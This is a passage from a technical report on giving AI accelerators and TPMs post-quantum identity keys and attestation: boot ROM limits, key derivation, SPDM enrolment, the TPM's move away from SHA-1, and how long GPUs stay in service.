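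The description comes from PROTECT's developers, who hold patents on it, and includes no outside test. They report working versions on several Microchip FPGAs and say that versions for Altera and Xilinx chips are under way. They also say that a patented mechanism protects PROTECT's own circuits from tampering, but do not explain it in detail. That mechanism is crucial on a chip with an elliptic-curve ROM, since a forger could otherwise load a bitstream without PROTECT. Lacking the AES key, the forger still could not decrypt the owner's design but could run a different one.

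To use this approach on a GPU, NVIDIA would have to write PROTECT as firmware, because a GPU, unlike an FPGA, cannot load new circuits. Code that attackers could not replace would have to run PROTECT before the rest of the firmware, and on an old GPU the only such code is the ROM. The GPU would also need a PUF or a device secret that this code could use, and spare fuses for the lock.

Someone not suspected of forgery would then have to set up every GPU in a trusted facility before the signatures became forgeable. Each firmware update would change the hashes, so the operator would have to get new stored values for every chip from someone authorised to approve them. NVIDIA has not published enough about the H100 to show that it meets any of these conditions. The first is the least likely, because it requires the H100's ROM to contain a check that NVIDIA has never described.

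A GPU maker could still use part of the idea in updatable firmware, by deriving decryption keys from a device secret and the hash of the code. If the ROM computed the hash and kept the device secret from the firmware, forged firmware would still run but could not read data encrypted for the genuine version. Chips with DICE already work this way.

### What an update can fix

In the table below, "only before the break" means that people who do not control the chip can rely on the fix only if the operator installed it before anyone could forge the firmware signature.

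| Problem | Can an update fix it? | What the fix assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's driver accepts firmware files without a post-quantum signature | Yes | The customer gets the new driver from a source that does not rely on the broken signature |
| Updatable code cannot handle larger signatures | Yes | The chip has enough memory |
| A thief steals one signing key, but the algorithm is sound | Yes | The chip has a spare key and a way to cancel the old one, and its operator installs the update |
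| Later firmware stages accept elliptic-curve signatures | Only before the break | The attacker cannot replace the first mutable firmware |
| The chip accepts older genuine firmware that lacks the new check | Only before the break | The chip has a fused version counter, and the attacker cannot sign new images |
| A separate root-of-trust chip passes forged firmware to the accelerator | Only before the break | The separate chip's own firmware stays genuine, and nobody bypasses it on the board |
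| The ROM relies on signatures although it could compare the image with a fused hash | Only before the break | The designers included this option, and a trusted person sets the fuses and disables the old check |
| The ROM can check only elliptic-curve signatures | No | |
| Forged first mutable firmware removes the checks on later stages | No | |
| The chip has no circuits to speed up post-quantum signatures | No | Slower software may be good enough |

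## Giving old chips post-quantum identity keys before the break

A firmware update cannot replace the boot ROM's signature check, but it may be able to give an old chip a new identity key. Many chips have a device secret, which is a random number rather than an elliptic-curve key. Breaking ECDSA does not reveal this secret, so a chip could safely derive an ML-DSA key from it.

Verifiers also need proof that the new key belongs to a particular chip. For now, the chip can prove this by signing the new key with its old one. Once attackers can forge the old key's signatures, they can pass off their own keys as the chip's, so the manufacturer or operator has to finish moving chips to new keys before then.

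### Deriving the new key

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes how a chip with DICE should turn its secret into keys, and it already accepts ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87. The updatable firmware never receives the device secret itself, but the value that the ROM computes from it works just as well as a starting point. On a chip whose ROM supports only elliptic curves, the steps would be:

1. At power-on, the ROM hashes the first mutable firmware and the chip's settings.
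2. The ROM computes a 32-byte value, C = KDF(device secret, H(firmware, settings)), where KDF is a one-way function that turns one secret into another.
3. The ROM locks the device secret and passes C to the firmware.
4. The updated firmware computes seed = KDF(C, label), where the label is a fixed piece of text.
5. The firmware runs ML-DSA's key generator on the seed. The same seed always produces the same pair of keys.

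The label should differ from the one for the chip's elliptic-curve key, so the two keys do not share a seed. The chip can erase the new private key when it powers down and recompute it at the next start.

The method fails if the chip's only secret is the elliptic-curve private key. Firmware could hash that key to make an ML-DSA seed, but an attacker who had computed the private key from the public key could hash it too and get the same ML-DSA key. This may be a problem for the H100, whose only fused secret may be its elliptic-curve identity key.

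Some chips can acquire a new secret after they leave the factory. Caliptra, an open design for a security block, has 256 fuse bits for "field entropy", a random value that the owner can add on delivery. The Open Compute Project recommends using this value in the owner's keys to protect against anyone who extracted the device secret earlier in the supply chain. The value would also give the owner a secret that does not depend on any elliptic-curve key.

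### How the old key vouches for the new one

The Open Compute Project's draft specification for device identity, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, includes a suitable procedure. The procedure is intended to let operators issue their own certificates, but it does not require the old and new keys to use the same algorithm.

SPDM, the protocol that carries attestation messages, already has a command for requesting a certificate. The device returns a certificate signing request, which contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The request proves that somebody holds the private key, but it does not prove that the key is inside a genuine chip. The draft therefore adds a signed envelope:

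1. The operator tells the chip which key it wants to certify and sends a 32-byte nonce.
2. The chip creates the signing request with the new key.
3. The chip places the request and the nonce in an envelope, together with a list of what went into the new key, such as the first mutable firmware or a value in the owner's fuses.
4. The chip signs the envelope with its existing attestation key and attaches that key's certificates.
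5. The operator checks the signatures, the nonce and the certificates.

An ML-DSA-87 public key and signature together take 7,219 bytes, and the format has room for 65,535. But the draft's contributors have not yet written the part on how an operator discovers which keys a device has, and they have written little about installing the new certificate beyond naming the SPDM command.

SPDM 1.4, dated 15 May 2025 in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), is the first version with post-quantum signatures. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), it supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and gives each signature algorithm its own bank of up to eight certificate slots. An operator can fill the ML-DSA bank while the chip still uses ECDSA for its connections. The chip and the verifier cannot negotiate two signature algorithms at once, so the verifier would have to run two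 exchanges to get both kinds of signature.

Devices that use an older version of SPDM, such as NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch chip with version 1.1, need a large update to support this. DMTF added certificate installation and the splitting of large messages in version 1.2, and support for multiple keys in 1.3.

A device also needs a way to check who may install certificates. Hilland and Henning (2025), in *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage*, described a separate DMTF standard for this. It was still in progress, and its first release would focus on public-key credentials. If those credentials used elliptic curves, anyone who could forge their signatures could issue the same commands as the operator.

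### Three forms of enrolment

Enrolment means recording a new key as belonging to a particular chip, in a place that verifiers trust.

The simplest record is a certificate for the new key, signed with the old one. The chip can make it without the manufacturer's help, and today a verifier could follow the signatures from the manufacturer root through the old key to the new one. After a break, an attacker could forge such a certificate for any ML-DSA key and backdate it. A certificate from 2026 would then count as evidence only if an independent log had stored its hash before the break.

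The manufacturer could instead check each chip's envelope and issue a certificate under a new post-quantum root. Any customer with the new root could then verify the chip, even after ECDSA is broken. If the manufacturer has followed Google's advice and kept no copies of the device secrets, it has to collect a public key from every chip before it can issue these certificates.

Google's profile includes an arrangement that would make this easier. The manufacturer stores a SHA-512 hash of each chip's public key, and an online authority issues the certificate on request. A manufacturer short of time could collect the hashes before the break and issue the certificates afterwards. The hashes for 100,000 chips take up only 6.4 megabytes.

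An operator can also issue the certificates itself under its own post-quantum root, so a later compromise of the manufacturer's root does not affect them.

The remaining option is for the verifier to keep a register of public keys. This suits a company checking its own machines, because it requires no new certificates. Outsiders would have to trust whoever keeps the register. An inspector who suspects a data centre's operator could not rely on the operator's register and would need a separate copy made on the day of enrolment.

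| | Certificate signed by the old key | Certificate from the manufacturer | Verifier's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The chip's operator | The operator and the manufacturer | The operator and the verifier |
| Who can check the chip later | Anyone with the old manufacturer root | Anyone with the new manufacturer root | Anyone who trusts the register's keeper |
| Value after ECDSA breaks | None without independent proof of its date | Unchanged | Unchanged, if nobody can alter the register |
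| Main weakness | Forgers can backdate it | The manufacturer may be slow or unwilling | It may mean little to outsiders |

An operator could combine these approaches. It could collect signed envelopes now, log their hashes with an outside organisation and keep its own register. If the manufacturer later created a post-quantum root, the manufacturer could use those records to issue certificates.

### Honest firmware and reachable chips

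Enrolment is reliable only if the chip is running genuine firmware at the time. False firmware could use the old key to sign an envelope containing a public key whose private half is on the attacker's computer. The operator would then enrol the attacker's key as the chip's. The attacker could later produce reports with valid post-quantum signatures, even after selling or destroying the chip.

Repairing the firmware would not remove the false key from the register. The envelope's list of inputs would not expose the fraud either, because the false firmware would have written that list. An operator can reduce the risk by checking the chip's measurements in the same session and comparing them with those from a separate root-of-trust chip, if the board has one. The safest time to enrol a chip is on delivery, before anyone with a reason to tamper with it has controlled it. For chips already in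 service, a suspicious inspector might want to watch a technician write genuine firmware to the flash memory before enrolment begins.

The chip also needs power, a connection to someone who can enrol it, and a restart to load the new firmware, which may mean interrupting a training run. Chips in storage, on isolated networks or with second-hand buyers could easily miss the deadline. After that, a signature from the old key would no longer distinguish a late chip from an impostor, so someone would have to examine the hardware. An owner who wanted to hide a chip could choose not to enrol it, and only other evidence, such as sales records, would reveal that it was missing.

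### Memory and speed on small processors

ML-DSA's long private keys need little permanent storage. An ML-DSA-87 private key takes 4,896 bytes, but a chip can rebuild it from a 32-byte seed. The chip also needs enough working memory to compute a signature and enough speed to answer verifiers promptly. Three experiments tested these requirements on small processors, but none used an AI accelerator.

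In *QR TPM in Programmable Low-Power Devices*, Fiolhais and Sousa (2023) added Dilithium, which became ML-DSA, to a software TPM. They ran it on two low-power processors that they considered comparable to those in real TPMs and took the median of 100 runs.

In *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy connected Keylime, a widely used attestation program, to a firmware TPM, which runs in a protected part of the main processor instead of in its own chip. They tested the combination on a laptop that emulated an Arm board.

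*Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a file-signing device built from a 168 MHz microcontroller and a secure element, a chip that stores keys and signs with them internally. The secure element supports only P-256, so the microcontroller has to compute the ML-DSA signatures.

| Experiment | Processor | P-256 signature | Post-quantum signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiolhais and Sousa | Arm, 900 MHz | 1.54 s | 1.59 s (Dilithium, level 3) |
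| Fiolhais and Sousa | RISC-V, 1.2 GHz | 3.17 s | 2.98 s (Dilithium, level 3) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Emulated Arm | 0.28 s | 0.72 s (ML-DSA-87) |
| Bin Junaid | Microcontroller with secure element | 0.09 to 0.13 s | 0.16 s (ML-DSA-65, median) |

Creating post-quantum keys took about as long as creating elliptic-curve keys. On the Arm processor, Fiolhais and Sousa created a Dilithium key in 1.55 seconds and a P-256 key in 1.59. In the Keylime test, creating the TPM's main identity key took 10.2 seconds with ML-DSA-87 and 9.9 with P-256.

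Fiolhais and Sousa argue that manufacturers could add post-quantum code to TPMs already in use, but their timings are weak evidence for this. On the Arm processor, signing and checking a signature each took between 1.52 and 1.59 seconds with RSA, P-256 or Dilithium. Most of that time was probably spent passing commands between programs rather than doing cryptography. They did not test the code on a real TPM, and they expect lattice schemes to need about ten times as much memory as current ones.

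Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that ML-DSA adds no delay to attestation. That is true compared with 2,048-bit RSA, since both took 0.72 seconds, but P-256 was more than twice as fast. The difference would hardly matter to a verifier that checks a chip every few minutes.

Zirah's figures are the most informative because they come from real hardware. Signing took from 58 to 520 milliseconds because ML-DSA discards any candidate signature that might leak information about the key and tries again, and the device needed between one and 24 attempts. ML-DSA-65 used about 76 kilobytes of main data memory, plus a separate 64-kilobyte memory for the key and large work buffers. ML-DSA-87 did not fit without a redesign. The processor that manages a GPU probably has far more memory than this, but the small security processor that starts before it may not.

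Zirah also shows how a new key can be easier to steal than the old one. The largest slot in its secure element holds 416 bytes, about a tenth the size of an ML-DSA-65 private key, so the microcontroller keeps that key in ordinary flash memory. On an earlier version of the board, with read protection switched off, Bin Junaid copied the key with a debugger and used the copy to make a valid post-quantum signature without the device. The P-256 key stayed safe in the secure element. Bin Junaid published no logs of the test, and a short circuit later damaged the board, so outsiders cannot check the result directly.

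The secure element could have stored a 32-byte ML-DSA seed, but it cannot do ML-DSA's arithmetic. It would have had to send the seed to the microcontroller for every signature, and an attacker could have stolen it from there.

Zirah requires both signatures, so the stolen key was not enough for a complete forgery. Verifiers of AI chips could also require both kinds of signature until ECDSA is broken. Otherwise, the upgrade might make a chip easier to impersonate for someone with physical access. Besides reading memory, an attacker can measure the chip's power use. Bin Junaid cites an attack by Chen and colleagues that recovered part of an ML-DSA secret from 157 power recordings of a similar microcontroller.

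### What forged firmware could do with the new key

The most serious objection is that enrolment leaves the boot ROM unchanged. If the ROM checks an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker could load forged firmware after the break. That firmware might use the new key or send it to the attacker, depending on how the chip derives the key.

If the key is derived from C, as in the five steps above, forged firmware receives a different value and cannot compute the enrolled key. It can create its own ML-DSA key, but no verifier has enrolled that key. The forger can still run any code on the chip but cannot produce a report that verifiers will accept.

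This protection extends to the rest of the start-up process if the genuine first firmware requires post-quantum signatures on everything it loads. An attacker who removes that requirement changes the firmware's hash and loses the key. Such a chip could therefore keep trustworthy attestation even with an obsolete ROM. An attacker could still exploit a bug that leaks C from the genuine firmware, or physically extract the device secret.

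A legitimate update to the first mutable firmware also changes the key. Before the break, the operator can enrol the chip again. After the break, the updated chip would have a new ML-DSA key authenticated only by an elliptic-curve signature. Manufacturers can reduce this problem by keeping that firmware small and finishing any changes to it before the deadline.

Google's profile also defines a more stable value, which the ROM computes without the firmware's hash. It depends on the public key that authorises the firmware, the chip's operating mode and an optional hidden input. A manufacturer could use this value to derive an ML-DSA key that would stay the same across firmware updates, but forged firmware that passes the same signature check would receive the same value. That firmware could send the ML-DSA seed derived from it to the attacker, who could then impersonate the chip from anywhere,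 even after the operator restored the genuine firmware.

Special hardware can prevent firmware from copying the key. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for version 2.1, a circuit unscrambles the 512-bit fused seed and writes it to a numbered slot in a key vault. The ROM gives the ML-DSA hardware the slot number, and the hardware returns only a public key or a signature. Forged firmware with access to such a slot could request false signatures while running, but could not copy the key. Firmware for this version is also harder to forge because it has both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one.

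| Source of the new key | Can forged first firmware sign with it? | Can forged first firmware copy it? | Does it survive a genuine update to that firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value tied to the firmware's hash | No | No | No |
| A value tied only to the manufacturer's signing key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vault that signs but never releases keys | Yes, if the firmware can use the slot | No | Depends on the key |
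| Ordinary flash memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chips with the newer Caliptra design hardly need a migration. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes two identity certificates from the factory, one for P-384 and one for ML-DSA-87. But CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ML-DSA and the vault's post-quantum extensions among the features of version 2.0, so chips with earlier versions lack that hardware. On those chips, the vault could even be an obstacle, because software that computes ML-DSA must read its seed, and the vault is designed to stop software from reading secrets.

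The H100 might belong in the table's first row, because it derives its attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, but NVIDIA has not said whether any updatable code receives a value that could seed a second key. A firmware TPM offers less protection. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that theirs is vulnerable to attacks on the firmware beneath it, which would include forged boot code.

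### When enrolment has to close

The deadline also depends on when an attacker could break the manufacturer's root key. The attacker could then certify an elliptic-curve key for a GPU that did not exist and use that key to authenticate an ML-DSA key, and the operator would enrol the fake GPU. The attacker could repeat this for any number of fake GPUs. IonQ's proposed quantum computer would need an average of about 41 days to break a P-256 root key, or roughly 140 days for a P-384 one.

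Operators can delay this by recording each chip's old public key now and accepting only those keys at enrolment. The attacker would then have to break the recorded keys one at a time, and IonQ's machine would break only two or three P-384 keys a year. The record would add little delay against a machine as fast as the one Google's team describes, which could break thousands a year.

Safe enrolment also depends on the firmware-signing key. Once someone can forge firmware, an operator cannot be sure that a chip is running genuine firmware when it enrols, even if its existing identity key is still secure.

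NIST's timetable is a poor guide to the deadline for giving old chips post-quantum keys. According to Bin Junaid, NIST's final transition report of October 2026 deprecates ECDSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035. A quantum computer able to break ECDSA might arrive sooner, and for P-256 the deadline may already have passed. If the rumours from December 2026 are right, a wealthy attacker could break the P-256 root behind Intel's host processors and enrol false ones. Enrolling genuine processors now would still protect against attackers who gain that ability later.

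The public evidence about P-256 remains indirect. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still urged businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Hurst argues that operators do not need to settle the question before they act. The possible losses support this view, since an operator that enrols its chips too early loses some working time, while one that enrols them too late may have to inspect or replace them. Valsorda is already planning for the possibility that attacks on elliptic curves or RSA improve within weeks or months.

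Because an attack could stay secret, operators should set a closing date for enrolment in advance and log the time of each enrolment with an outside organisation. If investigators later found that forgeries had begun in, say, March 2028, verifiers could keep the enrolments logged before then and reject the rest. Without the logged times, they would have to doubt every enrolment.

After the closing date, verifiers also have to stop accepting an elliptic-curve signature alone as proof of an enrolled chip's identity. Otherwise, an impostor could ignore the new key and answer with a forged ECDSA signature. A verifier using SPDM 1.4 can prevent this by offering only post-quantum algorithms when the connection begins.

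Buyers can avoid some of these problems by asking questions before they order. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA warned in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. For an accelerator without a post-quantum identity key, the manufacturer should be able to say whether the chip has a random device secret separate from its elliptic-curve key, which code can use values derived from that secret, and whether those values depend on the firmware's hash.

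## What the TPM's move away from SHA-1 shows about algorithm agility

Makers of security chips have replaced a weakened algorithm before. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip in most commercial PCs and servers, originally depended on a single hash function, SHA-1. After cryptographers found an attack on SHA-1 in 2005, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, redesigned the specification to accommodate any algorithm. Dell was still selling some computers with the old version in 2018.

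### One hash function throughout

A TPM stores keys, signs with them, and keeps a record of the software a computer has started. It only responds to commands and does not block anything by itself. Its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, according to *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013). Some TPMs are separate chips on the circuit board, while others are part of the main processor.

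The record is in a set of registers. In version 1.2 of the specification, each register holds 20 bytes, the length of a SHA-1 hash. Software cannot write to a register directly. It sends an "extend" command with the hash of the next program, and the TPM computes

new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ hash of the program),

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The result depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. For attestation, the TPM hashes the registers together with the verifier's nonce and signs the result.

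TPM 1.2 also relied on SHA-1 to store keys. The chip has little memory, so it encrypts most of its keys and stores them on the computer. Version 1.2 encrypted each key in a single operation with a 2,048-bit RSA "parent" key, which can handle at most 256 bytes. The designers left out symmetric encryption, which would have been simpler, because US export law would have required computer makers to keep records. To save space, the TPM encrypted only one of the two primes in an RSA private key and recovered the other by dividing the public key by the first.

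The same 256 bytes had to hold a hash of the stored key's public data and a hash of its password. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, compared with 20 for SHA-1, so the data would no longer fit. Cutting SHA-256 down to 20 bytes would have made the data fit, but the hash would have lost much of its strength. The Trusted Computing Group therefore could not replace SHA-1 without redesigning how the TPM stored keys.

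### What the attacks on SHA-1 endangered

SHA-1's designers intended that finding a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, would take about 2⁸⁰ steps. The 2005 attack reduced this to 2⁶⁹, and by 2013 the estimate was about 2⁶¹·⁵, roughly 370,000 times fewer steps than intended.

In a collision attack, the attacker chooses both inputs. A manufacturer's existing firmware is an input the attacker did not choose, so the SHA-1 attack did not let anyone make malware with the same hash.

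*SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2*, a review by the Trusted Computing Group, found that the chip was protected from collision attacks almost everywhere. Before hashing, the TPM usually adds a fresh random number or a secret value that an attacker cannot predict. Fixed data formats also leave little room for the chosen bytes that a collision needs. The exception was an RSA signing command that could hash its input first. The value it added came from outside the TPM, so an attacker who controlled that value might have obtained a signature on one message and attached it to another.

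In 2017, just after researchers published the first actual SHA-1 collision, outside experts disagreed somewhat about the risk to attestation. Gutmann (2017), in *TPM and SHA-1*, wrote that the most common use of TPMs was storing keys, for which SHA-1's problems were irrelevant, and doubted that anyone had a feasible attack on attestation. In the same discussion, Laurie (2017) described one that would be hard but not impossible. The attacker would write two versions of a program with the same hash, differing only in a few bits that switched malicious behaviour on or off. A verifier would approve the harmless version, and the attacker would run the other. But the harmless version would also contain the malicious code in dormant form, and the verifier might notice it.

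### Algorithm identifiers and parallel records

The Trusted Computing Group started work on TPM 2.0 right after the 2005 attack on SHA-1, although its own analysis had found little danger. *History of the TPM* (Arthur, Challener and Goldman, 2015) attributes this to a common assumption among cryptographers that algorithms only get weaker. The working group's original task was only to make the hash function replaceable, but longer hashes did not fit the old key format, so the project grew into a complete redesign.

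Version 2.0 of the TPM specification refers to each algorithm by a number from a separate list. When the Trusted Computing Group adds an algorithm, it assigns a new number and doesn't change the main specification. For example, the group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) records that CMAC, a way of authenticating messages with a secret key, received the number 0x003F in 2017.

| | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 |
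|---|---|---|
| Extend command | A register number and one 20-byte SHA-1 hash | A register number and a list of hashes, each labelled with its algorithm's number |
| Registers | One set, for SHA-1 | A separate set, or "bank", for each hash function in use |
| Stored keys | The parent RSA key encrypts the secret data directly, up to 256 bytes | A symmetric key encrypts the secret data, and the parent protects the symmetric key |

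The parallel banks allow a gradual move from SHA-1 to SHA-256. *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, part of the manual for the network encryption program strongSwan, shows an Intel TPM with a bank for each algorithm. The computer can record each program in both banks, so older verifiers can read the SHA-1 bank while newer ones read the SHA-256 bank.

Leaving the old SHA-1 bank unused can also create a weakness. If the start-up software records programs only in the SHA-256 bank, malware that runs later can fill the empty SHA-1 bank with the hashes of approved programs. A verifier that still accepts the SHA-1 bank would then treat a false record as genuine, even though nobody had found a collision. Start-up software can prevent this by adding a closing entry to every bank it does not use.

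Offering several algorithms creates a similar risk for keys, because a user might protect a strong key with a weaker parent. TPM 2.0 lets users check for this by showing them every key in the chain above a given one. It also requires any storage key that cannot leave the chip to use the same algorithms as its parent.

### Agile specifications and agile chips

The TPM 2.0 specification is agile in that it lets manufacturers design chips with new algorithms. An individual TPM is agile only if it can take on a new algorithm after it is sold. Each TPM offers only the algorithms that its maker built in or later adds through a firmware update. Osborn and Challener note that some TPMs cannot receive updates at all because their code is permanently fixed at the factory.

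The Trusted Computing Group divides its documents along similar lines. The main specification, or library, defines everything a TPM could do. A separate document for each type of computer, such as the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* for PCs, lists the algorithms a chip must include. Most manufacturers have little reason to include many more.

In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) tested what TPM 2.0 chips actually supported. Their collection covers six manufacturers and runs to mid-2023.

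| Algorithm | Share of tested firmware versions that support it |
|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 100% |
| SHA-256 | 100% |
| P-256 | 98% |
| P-384 | 41% |
| SHA-384 | 28% |

These percentages count firmware versions, not computers, so a version on millions of laptops counts the same as a rare one. They are consistent with Garrett's remark that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. The PC profile has required P-384 since 2020, but the requirement did not add the curve to chips already in use. The TPMs in NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays sign with P-384.

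If P-256 is as weak as the reports of December 2026 suggest, an operator can switch even an older TPM to RSA by creating an RSA-2048 key on the chip and signing attestation reports with it. Garrett points out that RSA signing is much slower, but this matters far less for attestation, where a TPM may sign one report every few minutes, than for a server that signs something for every network connection. The TPM's permanent identity, called its endorsement key, is almost always RSA-2048 already, according to Svenda and colleagues. But a large quantum computer would break both kinds of key, and an older TPM supports no alternative.

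### Weak keys in hardware and strong keys on disk

The owner of such a TPM could instead create a stronger key in software and keep it in a file. Garrett argues that the weaker key in the TPM may still be safer. An intruder who takes over the computer can copy a key file and use it anywhere, but normally cannot copy the TPM's key, even though they can ask the TPM for signatures.

The argument holds only if breaking P-256 costs more than extracting the key from the TPM, which Garrett puts at a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Nobody has published the cost of breaking P-256. Garrett looks to Chrome for a lower limit, since it still accepts P-256 keys from individual websites but rejects 1,024-bit RSA keys. This suggests that P-256 keys are harder to break, though Garrett treats this as a guess. If the rumour that Cook repeated is right, breaking a key costs at least $10 million, far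 more than extracting one from the TPM.

However, the two costs apply to different attackers. Extracting a private key usually requires physical access to the TPM, while computing it requires only the public key. A company that keeps its servers locked up may never have worried about extraction, so any affordable attack on P-256 would be a new danger to it.

For attestation, a post-quantum key stored in a file on disk is a poor substitute for a key in a TPM. It would stop outsiders from forging reports, but the machine's owner could copy the file to any other computer and forge them there. A P-256 key in a TPM would still prevent forgery by an owner who lacked the means to break the curve or extract the key.

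### How version 2.0 reached users

People got TPM 2.0 by updating a chip's firmware or by buying a new computer. Dell sold some computers with version 1.2 between 2015 and 2018 and later offered an update to 2.0 for certain models. The update replaced the whole command set on a chip already in use, so the hardware must have had enough memory and speed for version 2.0 from the start.

Dell does not say how many owners installed the update, and there seem to be no industry-wide figures for the share of computers that switched through an update or through replacement. Most of the switch probably came from new purchases, because Dell offered the update only for certain models from a few years, while every computer eventually needs replacing.

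Even a successful TPM update did not always make a computer eligible for Windows 11. Microsoft requires TPM 2.0 but also excludes Intel's sixth- and seventh-generation processors. Dell warns owners of computers with those processors that updating the TPM is not enough.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Cryptographers publish the attack on SHA-1, and work on TPM 2.0 begins |
| About 2008 | TPM 1.2 starts to appear in servers |
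| 2013 | The Trusted Computing Group publishes TPM 2.0 |
| 2015 | The first TPM 2.0 chips receive security certificates |
| 2018 | Dell is still selling some computers with TPM 1.2 |
| After 2019 | Dell's new models have only TPM 2.0 |
| 2025 | A draft of the PC profile bans SHA-1 |

Publishing the new specification therefore took eight years, certifying chips took about two more, and at least another four passed before one large manufacturer stopped using the old version in new models. Servers started receiving TPM 1.2 three years after the attack that prompted its replacement. SHA-1 lasted even longer, because version 2.0 chips for PCs had to support it for compatibility. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (draft, December 2025) finally listed it as "Not Allowed".

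### Post-quantum TPMs in 2026

In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group added post-quantum algorithms to TPM 2.0. The group had made the design flexible in response to the attack on SHA-1, although *What is post quantum cryptography, and how is TCG implementing it?* describes that flexibility as foresight. The group had hoped 2.0 would be the last major version, and it could add the new algorithms without starting again.

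Adding ML-DSA required more than assigning new numbers. A TPM normally signs a short hash, but ML-DSA, as the Trusted Computing Group adopted it, signs the whole message. The update therefore includes new commands that accept a message of any length, according to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). The accompanying PC profile, version 1.07, also enlarges the channel the computer uses to exchange data with the TPM.

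Post-quantum keys and certificates also need more storage, which a firmware update can't add to a chip. A TPM 1.2 usually had about 2 kilobytes of permanent memory for users' data. The December 2025 draft requires at least 11,026 bytes, mostly because a single certificate with a post-quantum key and signature can take 8,000 bytes.

TPM manufacturers were already advertising their products as ready for quantum computers, so in August the group published definitions in *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026). "PQC" stands for post-quantum cryptography.

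- A **PQC-ready TPM** meets all the requirements of PC profile 1.07. A list of corrections published three days later makes clear that this includes ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87, and that the weaker ML-DSA-44 alone is insufficient.
- A **PQC-upgradable TPM** does not yet meet the requirements but can do so after a firmware update. The update process itself has to resist quantum attacks.

The second condition rules out a TPM that checks its updates only with RSA or elliptic curves. At least one older chip, Infineon's SLB 9672, may meet it. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* (2022) announced that this TPM has an additional post-quantum check on its firmware updates. The check provides a safe way to deliver an update, but it doesn't commit Infineon to writing one that adds post-quantum algorithms. In 2026 Germany's information-security agency, BSI, certified newer firmware for this chip against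 a 2019 revision of the TPM library that has no post-quantum algorithms.

The Trusted Computing Group was still preparing its own certification for PQC-ready TPMs in August. Svenda and colleagues found that the first certified chips for each of the two previous revisions appeared about two years after the revision was published. At that pace, certified post-quantum TPMs would arrive in 2028. If computer makers then took as long to adopt them as Dell took to adopt version 2.0, they would finish switching their new models in about 2032, two years after the US government's deadline for its own migration. Manufacturers are under more pressure now than they were over SHA-1, so they may move faster.

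### How far AI accelerators resemble TPMs

Accelerators have the same gap between specification and chip. SPDM now supports ML-DSA, but NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch chip still uses an older version that does not. The Trusted Computing Group's condition for upgradable TPMs would rule out any GPU whose boot ROM accepts firmware with only an elliptic-curve signature.

TPM 2.0 derives its main keys from a stored random seed, and wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a firmware TPM that derives ML-DSA keys in the same way as RSA and elliptic-curve keys. An updated TPM can therefore produce a post-quantum key from the secret it already has. Some accelerators may lack this advantage. The H100, for example, may have no such secret apart from its elliptic-curve identity key.

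The slow move away from SHA-1 is a poor guide to the harm a slow move away from elliptic curves would do. The attacks on SHA-1 left almost every use of the TPM intact, but a break of ECDSA would let attackers forge any report. Few people also depended on TPM 1.2. Computer makers shipped it switched off, and Osborn and Challener wrote in 2013 that most TPMs had never been turned on.

Replacing the hardware is also far harder for accelerators. A separate TPM is cheap, and on some boards it sits in a socket. A GPU's identity key is inside the GPU, so replacing the key's hardware means replacing the processor. A new TPM in the same server can't substitute for a new GPU. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a PQC-ready TPM covers only the TPM's own functions. A server could therefore have one alongside eight GPUs that still sign with P-384.

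TPM buyers also benefit from a common standard. They can ask any manufacturer whether a chip meets profile 1.07, and Microsoft could push the whole PC industry towards TPM 2.0 by requiring it for Windows 11. NVIDIA was among the nearly 90 contributors to the new profile, as Poireault (2026) reports in *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims*, but the profile does not cover a GPU's boot ROM or identity key. Accelerator buyers have to ask each manufacturer about those separately.

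## How long AI accelerators stay in service

A GPU keeps its boot ROM and fused identity key for as long as it is in service, so owners who can't update a chip may have to wait for its replacement. Published estimates of a GPU's life range from two to ten years, largely because they measure different things.

| Lifetime | When it ends | Current figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting life | The company has finished spreading the purchase price over its accounts | Usually 5 or 6 years at large cloud companies |
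| Physical life | The hardware fails beyond repair | Perhaps 5 to 10 years |
| First owner's use | The buyer switches the chip off or sells it | About 7 to 9 years after launch for three older NVIDIA models |
| Total life, including resale | The last owner switches the chip off | No reliable figure |

### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The longer schedule makes annual profits look higher for the same chip.

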